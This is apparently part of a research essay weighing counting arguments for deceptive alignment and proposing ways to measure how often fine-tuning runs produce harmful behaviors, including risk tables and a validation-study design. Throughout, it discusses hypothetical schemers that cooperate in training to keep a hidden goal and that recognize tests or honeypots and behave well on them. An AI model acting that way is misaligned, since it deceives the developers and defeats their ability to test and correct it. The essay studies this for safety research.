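Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, assumes that training is varied enough that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then do equally well. An internally aligned model has the developers' objective as its own. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to that objective, such as "whatever my developers want", and works out what they want. A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated long-term goal, such as gold coins, and cooperates for now so that training won't change it. There is roughly one internally aligned objective, a moderate number of adequate pointers, and an enormous number of unrelated long-term goals.

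Hubinger then restates the argument in terms of description length. If every model consists of knowledge about the world, a planning procedure and an objective, all three kinds need about the same knowledge and planning, so they differ mainly in how many bits their objectives take to specify. A deceptive model's unrelated goal can be very short, whereas the aligned models' objectives get longer as the developers' wishes get more complicated. If training favors short descriptions, each bit saved doubles the odds, so a deceptive objective that is 30 bits shorter would have an advantage of about a billion to one. A bias toward fast computation would instead favor the aligned models, because a deceptive model needs extra reasoning to work out that it should cooperate. Hubinger expects this bias to be weak, because models that can compute more tend to generalize better.

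Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discusses a similar argument in a report on scheming. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, note that he finds a looser version more convincing. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. It doesn't require every goal to be equally likely, but it doesn't give a probability of scheming.

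### Functions, weights and goals

Belrose, who also worked on the local-volume estimator, and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. They consider a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit all the examples. Practically all of these functions get most other problems wrong, yet the trained network generalized. Belrose and Pope attribute the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them.

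In the discussion of their essay, Hubinger and others answered that one should count settings of the weights instead of functions. A simple function leaves more of the weights free to vary, so more settings produce it. Suppose a network's weights hold 1,000 bits. A general rule for addition uses 100 of them, so 2^900 settings produce it. Memorizing the examples uses 600 bits, and another 200 determine the answers to new problems. This gives 2^200 functions that memorize the examples, but only 2^400 settings produce any of them. Counting functions therefore favors memorization by 2^200 to 1, while counting settings favors the general rule by 2^500 to 1. Because counting settings correctly predicts generalization, the addition example does not refute it.

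Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, accepts that a sound argument would have to be about the volume of weights that lead to scheming, but thinks this volume is much harder to estimate than a count of functions. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about this volume, which the methods described above try to measure.

The disagreement is also about whether evidence from weaker networks applies to more capable ones. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a network to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video game level. The network learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Another commenter replied that a capable schemer would get the coin in every training episode whatever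 its goal, so moving the coin would not remove that goal. The game-playing network could not reason this way, so a scheming frequency of zero in such networks would reflect their limited abilities and be very weak evidence about more capable models.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have a separate "slot" that training could fill with any goal. They think a goal is a way of summarizing behavior, and that keeping the rest of a network ready to serve any goal would waste capacity. If they are right, the number of goals that could fill such a slot does not affect what training produces.

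### What a measurement would change in each argument

Experimenters can test a prediction of Hubinger's argument. If the description of a deceptive objective stays the same length while the description of an aligned one grows, deception should become more frequent as the training objective gets more complicated. An experimenter could create a series of ambiguous training sets, each of which fits the same short unintended rule and an intended rule that gets longer from one set to the next. If models do not learn the short rule more often as the intended rule gets longer, then training does not favor short descriptions, at least as the experimenter measures length. A rule that is short in English may take many weights to implement, so the experimenter would need several unrelated pairs of rules.

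Hubinger also says that the size of the gap matters and that nobody knows it. Being 10 bits "underwater" might be manageable, while 10,000 bits could require a fundamentally different kind of training. If a bit means a factor of two in the odds, an aligned outcome in one run out of 1,025 corresponds to a gap of 10 bits. Counting runs can measure only small gaps. If none of 1,000 runs is aligned, we can conclude by the rule of three only that the gap is probably more than 8 bits. Only volume estimates could measure a gap of 10,000 bits, or about 6,900 nats, but in a network with a million weights, a 1% error in radius changes the estimated log volume by more than that.

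Carlsmith's looser argument relies partly on the lack of an explanation for why training would avoid scheming. A low measured frequency of scheming in models capable of it would partly substitute for that explanation. A high frequency would support his conclusion without relying on the number of goals.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously in future systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. This is a degree of belief, which can differ from the fraction of training runs that produce schemers. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a training recipe always produces schemers and a 99.9% chance that it never does. A developer who trains 1,000 models with it will almost certainly get no schemers, but has a 0.1% chance of getting 1,000. If each run instead has an independent 0.1% chance of producing a schemer, there is a 63% chance of at least one among the 1,000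 models. With a reliable test for scheming, one run without a schemer is enough to rule out that the recipe always produces them. Showing that an independent risk is no higher than 0.1% per run takes about 3,000 such runs.

### From a behavior to a goal

Even an exact frequency for a behavior leaves open which goal produced it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define this ambiguity formally. Let S be the set of distributions of situations available for training. Let U be the training objective and Ũ another objective, and let Π*_σ(U) be the set of policies (rules for choosing actions) that do best by U under the distribution σ. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if

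$$\Pi^*_\sigma(U) = \Pi^*_\sigma(\tilde U)\quad\text{for every } \sigma \in S.$$

In one example, a human engineer supplies the labels for training an AI system to predict whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system could learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

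Friedl and colleagues call two objectives, U and Ũ, substantially divergent if, under some distribution, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U. They prove that if a training method may produce any agent that is fully capable on S, and S is ambiguous between two such objectives, then the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The proof shows that this is possible but doesn't give its probability. Real training has inductive biases, so it may produce agents that pursue one objective far more often than agents that pursue the other. Measuring how often each kind appears across training runs would show the size of that difference.

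Testing networks on additional inputs distinguishes only between objectives that call for different behavior on those inputs. Suppose a panel of experts finds subtle bugs that the engineer missed, and 700 of 1,000 fine-tuned networks flag them. The 700 could include both networks that report the truth and networks that predict the panel's verdict. If every truth-reporting network would flag these bugs, truth-reporting networks make up at most 70% of the 1,000, but their share could be much smaller.

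More generally, if networks with goal g show behavior b on the test with probability q, then

$$P(g) \le \frac{F_{\text{run}}(b)}{q}.$$

Suppose 0.1% of runs show a harmful behavior. If every network with the harmful goal would show it on the test, at most 0.1% of runs produced that goal. If only 1% of such networks would, the limit is 10%, and if only 0.1% would, there is no limit. For schemers, that fraction may be very small, because a schemer that recognizes a test has reason to behave well on it. Hubinger expects honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, to catch some early deceptive models but to stop working once models can recognize them.

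An experimenter can estimate q by training models to have the harmful goal and checking how many of them the test catches. The *Poser* benchmark did something similar with models that misbehave only when they are unlikely to be caught. But a model that came to scheme on its own might hide it better than one trained to scheme.

Belrose and Pope's view of goals reduces this problem but does not remove it. They argue that if two goals lead to the same behavior in every possible situation, the difference between them has no practical consequences. But a test covers only a small share of possible situations, so someone who holds this view still has to infer how a network behaves in the rest.

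### Grouping the behaviors

Which behavior is most common can depend on how the experimenter groups behaviors. For example, she might fine-tune 100 networks to judge code and group them by their answers on new inputs.

| What the network does on new inputs | Networks |
|---|---|
| Identifies incorrect code | 40 |
| Repeats the engineer's mistakes | 25 |
| Calls long programs incorrect | 20 |
| Calls everything correct | 15 |

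If she uses two categories, intended and unintended, the unintended one is more common, by 60 to 40. If she splits the unintended category into its three parts, the intended behavior is the most common of the four. The same issue arises in Wu and Jaburi's experiment, where networks learned one multiplication table 13 times as often as the other, but 93% learned neither, so even the more common table was unusual.

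Regrouping the behaviors changes their ranking, but the measured frequency of the intended behavior is 40% either way. The principle of indifference would give it 50% with two categories and 25% with four. Measuring avoids the worst of this problem, but the experimenter must still decide which categories matter. If only repeating the engineer's mistakes would be dangerous, the relevant figure is the measured frequency of that behavior, 25%.

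*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The paradox asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. Joining two random points on the circumference gives a probability of 1/3. Picking a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at a right angle to the radius gives 1/2. Picking the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle gives 1/4.

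For run frequencies, the training recipe is the method of drawing. For weight-space frequencies, it is the distribution that the experimenter chooses.

One commenter on the 2026 post replied that nearly any reasonable distribution over goals gives friendly ones a tiny share, unless someone builds very specific information into it. The post's author answered that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection regularly produces legs. Training could likewise make a rare kind of network common. The analogy illustrates why the volume hypothesis matters to this dispute, but it does not show that training will favor friendly goals, and the author accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence.

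### Longer training and new base models

Most of the frequencies in the experiments described above were measured after short fine-tuning, but developers may give their most capable models long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Turner limits his argument to pretraining followed by light training on human feedback. A commenter replied that many people who worry about deceptive alignment expect the most powerful systems to be those trained to act as agents. Turner agreed that such training could be more dangerous, but he did not find it obvious that it would lead to disaster.

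A behavior that is rare after short training can become common if models keep acquiring it. Suppose a model without the behavior has a 0.1% chance of acquiring it in each 100 steps. The table compares two versions of this process with a third case, in which the first 100 steps permanently determine whether the model has the behavior.

| Training steps | Models never lose the behavior | Models have a 0.9% chance of losing it every 100 steps | Settled in the first 100 steps |
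|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |

All three have the same frequency after 100 steps. Hubinger's account of how deception could arise resembles the first column. He argues that once the model understands its training, turning a short-term goal into a long-term one is a small change that immediately improves performance. After that, the model does well whatever its long-term goal is, so training exerts almost no pressure to change the goal. The second column applies if the extra reasoning that deception needs lowers reward enough for training to remove it sometimes. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by measuring the frequency at several training lengths. In reinforcement learning, she would also have to repeat the whole process with each seed, because the model's own outputs become its training data and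 an early chance difference can affect the rest of training.

Each new pretrained model needs its own measurement, because fine-tuning outcomes can depend much more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning seed. Suppose a developer has measured the frequency of a harmful behavior in ten pretrained models that differ only in their seeds. If an eleventh model also differs only in its seed, each of the eleven is equally likely to have the highest frequency, so there is a 1 in 11 chance that the new model is worse than all the others. In practice the next model is usually larger and has different training data, so even this estimate may not hold.

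### What a frequency of 0.1% means for a developer

If a behavior appears in 0.1% of runs, a developer who trains and deploys one model has a 0.1% chance of deploying a model with the behavior. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so either all the copies have the behavior or none do. The 0.1% is therefore not the share of conversations that go wrong. If 100 developers each deploy one model with the same independent risk, the chance that at least one model has the behavior is 9.5%.

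A developer who trains many models and keeps the one with the best score can face a higher risk, because the behavior may improve the score. Hubinger argues, for example, that a deceptive model would perform as well as its understanding of the training allows. If the score is unrelated to the behavior, the risk stays at 0.1% however many models she trains.

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and models with the behavior score d higher on average. If a fraction p of runs have the behavior, the chance that the best of N models has it is

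$$Np\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d)\,\big[(1-p)\Phi(x) + p\,\Phi(x-d)\big]^{N-1}dx,$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Inside the integral, one model with the behavior scores x and the other N − 1 models score lower. With p = 0.1%, the risks are as follows.

| Models trained | No advantage | d = 1 | d = 2 | Behavior always wins |
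|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 11% | 63% |

With an advantage of two standard deviations, choosing the best of 100 models makes the risk about 32 times as large. A developer can do this unintentionally, for instance by retraining until the results look good. Trying different learning rates or datasets has a similar effect, although the behavior's frequency may differ between runs.

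Testing models and rejecting those that fail can also reduce the risk. If about 0.1% of models have the behavior, and a test catches 90% of them and never rejects the others, a model that passes has a risk of about 0.01%. This calculation requires a known detection rate, which is hard to establish for a model that may recognize the test.

### A study to validate the cheaper measures

Developers could estimate these risks with far less computing power if local volume, the LLC, random changes to the weights or samples from the base model predicted how often a behavior appears across fine-tuning runs. To test this, an experimenter could choose 20 ambiguous training sets and define three behaviors for each, which she expects to range from rare to common. She would fix the test inputs and thresholds, then train the example networks needed to estimate volume and the LLC, and record all the estimates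 before starting the runs that will test them.

With 300 fine-tuning runs per training set, the study needs 6,000 runs for one pretrained model and 30,000 for five. These totals assume that each network is tested for all three behaviors, and they would triple if every behavior needed its own training set. At 300 runs, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points for a behavior with a frequency of 50% and 1.3 points for one at 5%. A study of 6,000 runs is feasible for small models, since Warstadt and colleagues carried out more than half as many (3,471) with RoBERTa models.

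The experimenter would score each measure in two ways. Rank correlation shows whether behaviors with higher estimates are more common. Calibration shows whether behaviors with an estimate of, say, 20% occur in about 20% of runs. A measure can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, if it gives 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% for behaviors whose frequencies are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, its ranking is perfect but its estimates are too low by a factor of 20. The LLC is not a probability, so the experimenter would have to use some of the training sets to fit a formula that converts it into one, then test the formula on the others.

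The number of training sets limits the precision of the rank correlation more than the number of runs does. If all 60 behaviors were independent, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.40 to 0.74. But behaviors that share a training set are related, and if the 60 carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval widens to about 0.20 to 0.83.

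Researchers should also compare each low-compute measure with a small pilot of real fine-tuning runs. If the true frequencies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result of a single run, counted as 1 if the behavior appears and 0 if it doesn't, has a correlation of 0.58 with them. The share of ten runs in which the behavior appears has a correlation of 0.91. A low-compute measure would have to do better than a pilot that takes the same computing power, which is hard for common behaviors.

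Yang and Park recently attempted part of such a study. Across all their models, pretraining loss had a correlation of −0.41 with accuracy after fine-tuning, but it could not identify the few models that generalized well. A validation study should therefore also report how well each measure identifies the behaviors at the extremes.

*Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) predicts how much data a model needs to learn a task, using a measure of task difficulty called CoS-Low. The paper fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks, with between 50 and 5,000 examples of each and three seeds for sampling the examples. CoS-Low also worked for other model families, but less well. The paper tests a low-compute predictor across many tasks, as the proposed study would. However, CoS-Low predicts how quickly a model learns the intended task, and three seeds are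 too few to measure how often a model learns something else.

Low-compute measures would be most useful for rare behaviors, because a pilot of ten runs will almost never contain one. These measures are also hardest to validate for rare behaviors. In 300 runs, a behavior with a frequency of 0.1% would appear 0.3 times on average, and one with a frequency of 0.01% would appear 0.03 times, so the study could not tell them apart. Observing about ten cases of the 0.1% behavior would take 10,000 runs on a single training set.
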